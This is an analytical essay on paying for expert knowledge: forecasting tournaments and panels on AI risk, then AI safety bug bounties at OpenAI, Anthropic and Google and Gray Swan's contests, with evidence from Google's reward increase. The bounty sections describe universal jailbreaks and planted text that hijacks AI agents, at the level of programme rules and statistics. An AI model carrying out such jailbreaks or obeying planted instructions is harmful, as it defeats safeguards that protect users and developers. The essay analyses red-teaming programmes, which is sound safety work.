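The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its full report counts 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online summary, reverses the two numbers. The full report's numbers are correct, because its breakdown of 32 AI experts, 15 generalists and 33 specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risks adds up to 80.

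Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams into mixed groups and finally showed each group another group's reasoning. They rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For superforecasters, long tournaments are an established hobby, while for experts this one was an unusual addition to a full-time job. Several participants later described losing energy. One took part less than planned because of the effort and waning motivation. Another said that experts and superforecasters began talking to each other only after months of work, when posting in the discussions was optional. A third kept going because of a sense of commitment, belief in forecasting,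 and the money, part of which was a reward for staying in.

The experts who entered weren't typical. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This selection makes the group's average a poor guide to what experts in general believe. It isn't adverse selection, though, because these experts weren't joining to profit from private knowledge at others' expense.

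By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. On the AI questions, however, experts and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to what happened, though the experts' probabilities were consistently higher.

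| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Knowledge of the field apparently helped, although four related questions are a small sample. Forecasters paid by a scoring rule would have earned little for that knowledge. At $1,000 a point, someone who gave the experts' 8.6% chance of a gold medal would have waited three years to earn $119 more than someone who gave 2.3%.

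The typical participant also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A sponsor therefore gains from more forecasters even when few of them forecast well on their own.

Fading effort probably doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed about AI risk at the end. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 25%, and another put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and largely understood one another's arguments, but they hardly changed their estimates.

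### A panel that pays by the survey

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) requires less work at a time. Since June 2025, it has sent members five or six forecasting questions about once a month. When Murphy and colleagues described it in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Experts get $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each, which is roughly $227 an hour, though this excludes time spent on research outside the survey. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend about twice as long. Members can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations, and answering an extra question never lowers their chance of an accuracy prize. But most of an ordinary member's reward is a flat fee, which competition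 from insiders doesn't reduce.

The organisers wrote to leading academics, conference authors, think tank staff and employees of AI companies. Most people they approached never took part, and industry staff were the hardest to recruit.

| Group | On the full list | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
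| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

(The table sorts people by how the organisers found them. It adds up to 280, not 339, probably because it omits experts who arrived by other routes, such as a recommendation from another invitee.)

Many who joined LEAP have stayed. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, then by only 4%. The first figure may be too high, because LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in the second survey, which implies a fall of at most 18% from a total of 339. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. That is about two-thirds of the number who had taken part in any of the first three. By contrast, the 2022 tournament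 lost half its experts in four months. LEAP's short surveys and steady pay are a plausible reason for the difference, although the people and the questions also differed.

In the ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

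Brier scores barely reward work on questions about rare events. If the true chance by 2030 were 2%, nearly seven times the experts' figure, a forecaster who discovered this would gain an average of 29 cents if the sponsor paid $1,000 a point. A logarithmic scoring rule penalises mistakes about small probabilities more heavily, but the sponsor would still have to wait for rare events to find out who was right.

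### Do laboratory staff take part?

Some employees of top AI laboratories take part, but fewer than their share of the invitations would suggest. Of the people Murphy and colleagues invited, 18% worked at these laboratories, compared with 8% of those who responded. Twenty of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Nobody has established why the rest stayed away. A fee of $167 is small for a well-paid engineer. The organisers also took some industry addresses from a business database, so some invitations may never have arrived. Several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information, so confidentiality matters to some of those who did join.

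An employee who knows an unpublished test result can't forecast truthfully without hinting at it, and being deliberately vague lowers their score. Forecasting American electricity use gives away no secrets, but a 97% forecast that an employer's next model will pass a named test comes close to revealing the result. Prizes may add to the risk, because an employer that dismisses staff for betting on company secrets, as OpenAI did, might view a panel's accuracy prize the same way.

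Insiders on the panel have most reason to keep quiet on the questions they know most about, whereas in a prediction market they would have most reason to trade on them. Their silence protects the other forecasters, but the sponsor doesn't get the information.

The missing staff may not make the panel's published medians worse. When Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to the laboratory employees who responded, raising their share to 16%, the results barely changed. Forecasts also differed only slightly between industry staff, academics and policy researchers. But the absent employees might have given different forecasts, since those with the most sensitive knowledge may be the least likely to respond.

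The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts with events. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd is a panel member, and his own forecasts, which he describes as "rushed", were more optimistic than most but still far too low. He judged AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic, which suggests that people inside the companies knew something useful. But leaders choose when to make predictions and have products to promote, so their public statements are hard to compare with survey answers.

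Adding laboratory staff to the panel could not have corrected an error of that size through the median alone. Even if all of them had given higher forecasts than everyone else, raising their share from 8% to 18% would have moved the panel's median only from the 54th to the 61st percentile of the other experts' forecasts. Only 23% of the whole panel expected a score of even 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. To benefit from a knowledgeable minority, a sponsor would need to report that group's forecasts separately or give more weight to people with good records.

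Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In a separate survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking ability and is the most relevant of the three to safety.

Recruiting more people may soon matter less for questions that can be forecast well from public information. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, out of 274, did about as well as ten professional human forecasters. Experts with unpublished knowledge are harder to replace, and a fixed fee and a confidentiality agreement give them the least reason of anyone to speak.

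### Scoring answers that nobody can check

A tournament can't pay participants within their lifetimes for accurate forecasts about 2100. Sponsors can ask shorter-term questions and trust the long-term forecasts of whoever does best, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. In the follow-up that Rodriguez and Harris discuss, even the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 would have narrowed the 25-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point on average.

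Conditional questions are a further problem because only the forecast for the scenario that occurs can ever be scored. The panel's tenth survey, from June and July 2026, asked what would happen under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress was rapid and 1.65 million if it was slow.

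Another option is to let the panel decide the answer. In the eighth survey, the test for artificial general intelligence was whether more than half of panel members would agree that it existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The result of such a question depends on who is still on the panel. If 45% of members agreed and a fifth of the others then left, the share in agreement would rise to just over half without anyone changing their mind.

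*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that predicting the panel's answers is also different from predicting AI progress. LEAP had asked what percentage of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 25%, however likely they think rapid progress is. The institute later corrected the wording.

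In reciprocal scoring, a sponsor divides forecasters into groups and pays each person for predicting another group's median answer. If the other group is careful and well informed, studying the evidence is the best way to predict its answer. The sponsor can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2100. Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring among the methods that the panel may adopt, but they used no method of this kind in the first three surveys.

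This scoring rule can reward conformity. Suppose a researcher's unpublished experiment implies a 30% chance of some disaster, and the researcher expects the other group to say 5%. If the group does say 5%, stating 30% costs the researcher $62.50 at $1,000 a point, while stating 5% costs nothing. This gives people a financial incentive to look for evidence that others will also find and to withhold what only they know. They can also lose money by misjudging their colleagues' views. In the 2022 tournament, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

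A method devised by the psychologist Drazen Prelec gives some protection to people with minority views by rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 15% of a panel gives an answer that members expected from only 5%, those who gave it score well. But the method requires several people to have seen the same evidence, so it doesn't help a researcher working alone.

The researcher could instead show the evidence to the other forecasters before they answer. If it convinces them, an honest forecast will also match the group's. Both of the institute's projects pay for good written arguments, which gives people a reason to share what they know. But persuasion may fail. After months of argument in 2022, most people's views on AI risk had barely changed.

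## What keeps researchers out of AI safety bounties?

In most safety bounties, only the developer can judge a report, and it does so after reading it, whereas the sponsor of a forecasting tournament can eventually check a forecast against what happened. Researchers who doubt that the developer will judge fairly may decide not to look for flaws. That would help explain why current programmes have paid out so little, but so would narrow rules, closed entry and better safeguards.

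### Paying for something the buyer already has

Anyone selling a jailbreak faces a problem that Kenneth Arrow described for information in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't value information before seeing it and needn't pay afterwards. A seller who expects this keeps the information secret or never collects it. Patents reduce the problem for inventors, who can show an idea to a buyer and still own it, but someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot has no such protection.

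A bounty requires researchers to disclose a flaw before they are paid. Under the May 2026 terms of Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. Anyone who submits a report gives Anthropic full rights to use it to fix the problem, and researchers may not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. A company could hardly run a bounty without that last rule, because allowing such demands would invite extortion, but the rule also prevents researchers from bargaining before they submit a report.

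Outsiders find it especially hard to judge whether a flaw is new. In the same terms, Anthropic warned that it was already working on a general fix for one class of flaws in its coding tool, Claude Code, and would probably close further reports of them as duplicates. Without that warning, a researcher could spend time finding a genuine flaw that no other outsider had reported and earn nothing because Anthropic's staff already knew about it.

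An AI developer may have the information before anyone reports it, because a researcher who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every attempt, including the one that works. Staff would still have to notice that attempt among millions of other conversations, but the researcher can't keep it entirely secret while deciding whether to sell.

To earn a reward, a researcher must usually convince the developer that a flaw is real, new, in scope and serious. If the researcher puts the chance of each at 80%, independently of the others, the chance of being paid for a flaw already found is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Suppose the reward is $10,000, the researcher has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and the search takes $1,000 worth of time. The search would earn $2,000 on average if payment were certain. At 41% it would earn only about $820, which is less than the time is worth, so the researcher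 doesn't search. The developer can estimate the chance of payment much better than the researcher can.

Developers still pay, partly because they want more reports. Suppose a developer could save $5,000 by refusing a valid claim. It expects one report from each of ten other researchers, each worth $2,000 more than the reward, and any researcher who learns of the refusal will stay away. If all of them learn of it, the developer loses $20,000. If fewer than a quarter do, refusing is profitable. Most bounty managers probably don't think this way, and rewards are a tiny expense for a large AI company. But researchers can't see a manager's motives, so they rely on what they hear about past decisions.

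### The current programmes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all pay for some kinds of AI flaw. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. This was slightly overstated, since Anthropic had already been rewarding invited researchers for such findings, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published the same day.

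| Programme | Start | Who may enter | Scope | Top reward | Confidentiality | Known participation and payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Anyone | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, account abuse; no jailbreaks | $7,500 (reported) | Not stated at launch | Six rewards by June 2026; recent average $250 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | July 2025; ongoing since July 2026 | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement | Not published |
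| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | August 2024, in several versions | Invited or approved researchers | Universal jailbreaks, now on biology questions | $35,000 | Confidentiality agreement | 183 active participants in an early round |
| Anthropic open challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 | Participants asked to follow a disclosure policy | 339 participants; $55,000 paid |
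| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Mid-2026 | Security researchers | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not published |
| Google's AI bounty | Earlier version running by July 2025 | Anyone | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks, model theft; no jailbreaks | $20,000 | Public disclosure allowed | Not published |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest | October 2026 | Anyone | Planted text that hijacks agents | $300,000 shared | None reported for the public contest | About 15,000 people in the wider community |

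A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. The figures for the top rewards in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and Google's programme come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical forum post from June 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the $7,500 figure.

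In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no bounty for jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta's programmes covered only privacy and security problems.

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a series of short rounds. The first covered only ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the second round, moved to GPT-5 and took applications for three weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) narrowed the scope to GPT-5.5 in one desktop product. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and moved it to GPT-5.6. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won.

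### How little the public bounty has paid

The most reliable date for the public launch of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is 25 March 2026, the date on OpenAI's launch post. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives 26 March, and the June forum post gives July 2025. The forum post's date may be that of the first biology bounty, which opened in July 2025, mistakenly applied to this programme.

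A few days after the launch, DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the programme had rewarded two flaws, for an average of $500. By June the programme had paid six rewards, according to the forum post, and the average over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. If both counts are right and the three-month average excludes the first two rewards, the other four were $250 each. The total would then be about $2,000, as much as OpenAI paid Uzonyi for one report about leaked medical records.

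OpenAI's older security bounty has been much busier. It rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. A day after OpenAI announced it, Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had identified 14 vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Many people already knew how to look for ordinary software flaws and had experience with such programmes.

The gap in rewards has since widened. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top security payout to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is 23 times the top safety reward reported in March. A skilled researcher who could do either kind of work would have a good reason to choose security, even if they trusted OpenAI to judge safety reports fairly.

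These counts cover only the reports that OpenAI rewarded, so they don't measure participation. Six rewards could have come from ten reports, which would mean the programme has too few participants, or from ten thousand, which would mean the problem is the quality of the reports or the strictness of the rules.

### Anthropic's open challenge

Anthropic's February 2025 challenge shows that a safety bounty can attract many participants. For a week, anyone could try to make a version of Claude with extra safeguards answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Two days in, the company announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

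Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, one borderline and two not universal. Two of the four had won the advertised prizes, and Anthropic chose to pay the other two as well, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total.

The average was $162 for each of the 339 participants who passed at least one level, or about $15 an hour. Altogether, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge, which lowers the average to $3.94 a person and less than $5.50 an hour. The apparent cost of attracting participants therefore depends heavily on whether those who passed no levels are counted. Rethink Priorities' estimate for traditional bug bounties, one participant per $50, lies between the two per-person averages.

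Most participants in Anthropic's challenge earned nothing, and anyone who started in the first two days did so before there was a prize, so money can't have been the only attraction. Entry was quick and open, and participants learned from an automatic grader whether they had passed each level, without waiting for a reviewer. The grader made some mistakes, and Anthropic rechecked the submissions of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. Anthropic published the results within days of the end.

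This design avoided much of Arrow's paradox because Anthropic had fixed the questions and prizes before anyone won, and entrants could see their progress. The company still had to decide which jailbreaks counted as universal, but it settled the doubtful cases by paying more than it had promised. That would reassure researchers deciding whether to enter the next challenge.

The challenge is a poor guide to how many people a permanent bounty would attract. It was new, it lasted only a week, and people could treat it as a game. An open programme with the same rules might draw far fewer people in its second year.

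### Why a crowd can reveal very little

In 2022, OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on harmful or otherwise problematic outputs from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in credit for using OpenAI's models. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher felt none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in the contest's design, and suggested asking each entrant for several examples of one specific issue.

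About 98% of the people who tried Anthropic's challenge didn't pass a single level, and only one entry contained a method that Anthropic judged clearly universal. A developer looking for a rare flaw learns mostly from the best few entrants, so another thousand beginners may add little. Ordinary entries can still show which known problems are most common, and Rethink Priorities thinks this information is more useful than any single submission.

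An unsuccessful search also provides information, but how much depends on who was searching. In the earlier invited bounty, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found none. If one person in 339 could find such a jailbreak, as in the open challenge, the chance that nobody in a group of 183 could is (1 − 1/339)¹⁸³, or 58%.

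The calculation is only a rough guide, because Anthropic had screened the invited group, and more skilled testers would be less likely to miss a flaw. Anthropic was also testing a different version of its safeguards. But the result shows that a bounty that turns up few flaws is hardly evidence of a safe system unless readers know how many testers took part and how experienced they were. Developers should publish those figures along with the number of flaws found.

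### Are there few payouts because the systems are good?

According to the June forum post, the most likely explanation for OpenAI's few rewards is that its systems are robust. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides some support for this. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of under $300.

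However, that test measured resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI's public bounty excludes, so it is better evidence of why few people might win the biology bounty than of why the public one had given only six rewards. It also suggests that some developers whose models have easily found flaws don't pay for reports of them. Google excludes jailbreaks, and xAI, which makes Grok, had no jailbreak bounty in the 2025 comparison.

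Better safeguards can reduce participation. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of a company that runs such contests for AI developers. When the contests began in September 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Safeguards have since improved, and testing an AI agent takes more technical skill than testing a chatbot. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this testing.

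Gray Swan's online community has not shrunk from its peak of about 15,000, but Fredrikson says it would have if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites top performers to join paid testing work. AI companies pay Gray Swan to test their models, so Fredrikson has an interest in making the job sound difficult. Even so, his account shows how participation could fall without distrust or hidden information, because fewer people make the effort as flaws become harder to find.

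Gray Swan's latest contest also limits a problem with ordinary bounties, which is that sponsors can save money by rejecting entries. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up a $300,000 prize fund. If the organiser always pays out the whole fund, rejecting one entry only moves the money to another entrant.

### What the rules leave out

Narrow scope certainly explains some of the missing reports, because the public programmes at OpenAI and Google tell people not to expect payment for jailbreaks. OpenAI's reason, quoted in the forum post, is that such problems are complex and traditional security fixes don't work on them. A software company can often fix a bug by repairing one line of code, but an AI developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, so it could keep paying for reports without getting much safer.

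OpenAI considers other flaws case by case, but only if they lead directly to user harm and can be fixed with specific steps. A researcher who can't see inside the system may know that it fails without knowing how to fix it. The forum post calls OpenAI's standard vague and asks the company to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports. Examples would help researchers more than a longer list of rules because they would show how OpenAI applies its rules.

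The requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time is another obstacle. A less reliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If 1,000 people's AI agents read a page containing planted text that works 10% of the time, the text will hijack about 100 of them. The rule could also exclude some attacks that meet it. If a reviewer ran ten trials of an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50%, there would be a 38% chance that it worked fewer than five times.

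Developers need some reliability threshold because a model can give different answers to the same input, and engineers can't tell whether they have fixed a problem they can't reproduce. According to the forum post, OpenAI's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. This is fairly easy to show for an attack that takes seconds to repeat, but much harder for a rare failure that appears only after an agent has worked for hours.

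Researchers also have to predict how serious a developer will consider a flaw. In mid-2026, Anthropic said there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

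A shared scale would make payments more predictable if developers tied their rewards to it, though Anthropic's draft doesn't propose this. Developers would first need to adjust the scale, because it gives a technique zero for how easily an attacker could find it when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for measuring danger, but rewards based on it could pay researchers less for keeping a jailbreak secret than for publishing it.

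### Why developers screen people and ask for secrecy

Anthropic's main stated reason for running its bug bounty by invitation is that limiting entry lets it give timely feedback (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Slow replies are a common complaint about bug bounties, so a small programme that answers its participants may serve them better than a large one that doesn't. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to open the programme more widely, but in June 2026 its paid jailbreak bounties, apart from the week-long challenge, still required an invitation or an approved application.

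Screening also lets a developer give testers more access. The researchers Anthropic invited tested safeguards it had not yet released. Gray Swan sometimes runs private contests, covered by confidentiality agreements, in which it gives vetted people models with no safeguards, something an open contest couldn't safely do.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a jailbreak remains dangerous until the developer fixes it, and the answers it produces may be dangerous for much longer. Rethink Priorities warned that bounties on more capable systems could generate very harmful outputs or leak sensitive details. It recommended reviewing every year whether public testing was still safe. A developer can reasonably refuse to let testers publish their prompts and the model's answers about biological weapons.

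OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the first biology bounty covered prompts, answers, findings and all communications. A ban on revealing communications can stop researchers from telling others how long they waited, why OpenAI rejected a report or whether it paid fairly. A developer's main reason to pay for information it has already seen is that other researchers will hear if it doesn't. A broad agreement therefore removes some of the evidence that would persuade cautious people to take part.

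Secrecy has other drawbacks for researchers. An academic who needs publications may get nothing useful from months of confidential work. Someone who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may be unable to warn the competitor. Rethink Priorities also worried that bounties could reduce what the public learns by paying people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have published.

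A narrower agreement could keep dangerous material confidential while letting participants discuss response times, payments and reasons for rejection. Developers could also publish totals without revealing any techniques. Anthropic did this after its open challenge, reporting how many people passed each level. It also named the winners, with their consent or at least without recorded objection.

According to the forum post, bug bounties have a poor reputation for fair pay, and Uzonyi's experience shows how a dispute can arise, but no study has measured how many researchers stay away because of distrust. Closed entry and narrow scope are much better documented, since they appear in the programmes' own rules. They would keep many people out even if every researcher trusted the developers.

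### Would legal protection or a shared form help?

Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. But Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the researcher must submit the report without conditions. The same policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and gives an email address for reporting them, so a researcher who tests for jailbreaks could reasonably wonder whether the safe harbour applies.

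A clear promise can stop the developer from suing, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. Anthropic's clause also doesn't cover whether a researcher can keep their account, which they may need for their work. In some cases, no developer can offer protection. Longpre and colleagues note that when a model produces child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime, and few reporting systems include instructions for this case.

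Anonymous reporting would reduce the legal risk, but only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it. Anonymity would also make it harder to pay reporters and impossible to screen people who work on dangerous topics. It is therefore a better fit for researchers who mainly want a flaw fixed than for those who need the money.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a shared form, to reduce the effort of reporting. Existing systems collect between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and a researcher whose finding affects several developers may have to complete a different form for each. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any combination of developers, security agencies and public databases.

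Bounty rules may limit whom researchers can warn about a flaw. Under Anthropic's policy, they can tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' products. But Anthropic asks them not to reveal a flaw in its own products to anyone else until it agrees in writing. Sending the same report to a public database could therefore break the rules, so a researcher might have to choose between getting the reward and warning more people.

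FLARE-AI also leaves Arrow's paradox largely unsolved, because the reporter still hands over the information before anyone agrees to pay. But if a security agency received the same report, the developer would no longer hold the only record, and the agency could confirm in a dispute what the researcher had found and when. The agency still couldn't tell whether the developer's staff had found the flaw first.

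There is no evidence yet that either safe harbours or the FLARE-AI reporting form raises participation. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours essential but don't measure their effect. They had security researchers report real flaws using early versions of FLARE-AI, and fixed the problems the researchers found, such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. This shows that people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave open for future research whether more people will report flaws because of it.

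## Do higher rewards and stricter entry rules change who reports flaws?

The best evidence on how pay and entry rules affect participation comes from software security, because AI safety bounties are new and their sponsors publish few figures. When Google tripled its top reward, it received many more reports of the most valuable flaws but did not attract more newcomers. The effect of entry rules is harder to judge. Sponsors have adopted them to cope with large numbers of worthless reports, but the rules can also drive away experts.

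### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. It had barely changed its rewards since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who worked at Google, studied the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using Google's internal records from January 2023 to December 2024. The records cover 957 separate flaws from 487 researchers. The comparison group was 367 flaws from two other Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same.

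After the change, the average payment rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, and the number of flaws reported rose by 37%. The supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward, was therefore only 0.21. It was much higher for the most valuable flaws.

| Type of flaw | A month before | A month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
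| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional-quality report | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Severity is how bad the attack is, and the tier is how important its target is. One flaw can belong to several of these groups.

The intervals are wide because valuable flaws are rare. For exceptional-quality reports, the data fit both a weak response to pay and a very strong one. Google had been receiving a top-tier flaw only about once every three months, so a few more or fewer early reports would have greatly changed the estimated elasticity.

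The elasticities also use the average amount Google paid, which depends on what researchers find as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards hadn't changed.

Each additional flaw cost Google more than the average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws it would have received anyway. Multiplying the average payment by the average number of flaws per month gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reported flaws, each additional flaw cost about $11,500. The same calculation gives $16,800 for each additional exceptional-quality report.

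### Did the money cause the increase?

Google didn't assign the higher rewards at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested whether reports jumped in July 2024 by more than the existing trend would predict. They found a statistically significant jump for top-tier flaws, a borderline one for exceptional-quality reports, and no clear jump for high-severity flaws or for the total. A gradual effect would be easy to miss with this test, since a serious flaw can take months to find.

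The comparison programmes had no significant increase in any of the valuable types, which supports the idea that pay mattered, but these programmes cover different software. Google's new price list also described its top category differently, so some of the rise could come from a change in how reviewers labelled flaws.

In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier and exceptional-quality flaws still became more common. The finding about valuable flaws is therefore more trustworthy than the finding about the total.

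Both valuable types tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier flaws. By then AI tools had spread and other companies had raised their rewards, so the data can't show how long the effect of a reward increase lasts.

### Who found the extra flaws?

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the increase, but a small group of them were unusually productive in their first six months. None of this group had come from another Google programme. Existing participants also found more top-tier and exceptional-quality flaws, while the share of flaws in ordinary Google products fell by about half.

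Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. Paying them more changes little. Professionals choose where to spend their working time, so a higher reward can persuade them to switch targets or companies.

Some of Google's gain may therefore have come from other companies. The study found no major competitor that raised its rewards in the same period, so Google's pay rose relative to that of its main rivals. If several AI developers raised their safety rewards together, they would partly be bidding for the same people, and each would probably gain less than Google did.

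### Why pay seems to matter less on HackerOne

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to rewards was only 0.1 to 0.2 for the typical programme on HackerOne. They used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes that paid cash between 2014 and 2020. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, and their estimates imply that doubling its average reward would bring in about half a report more. They concluded that most security researchers cared mainly about other things, such as experience and reputation.

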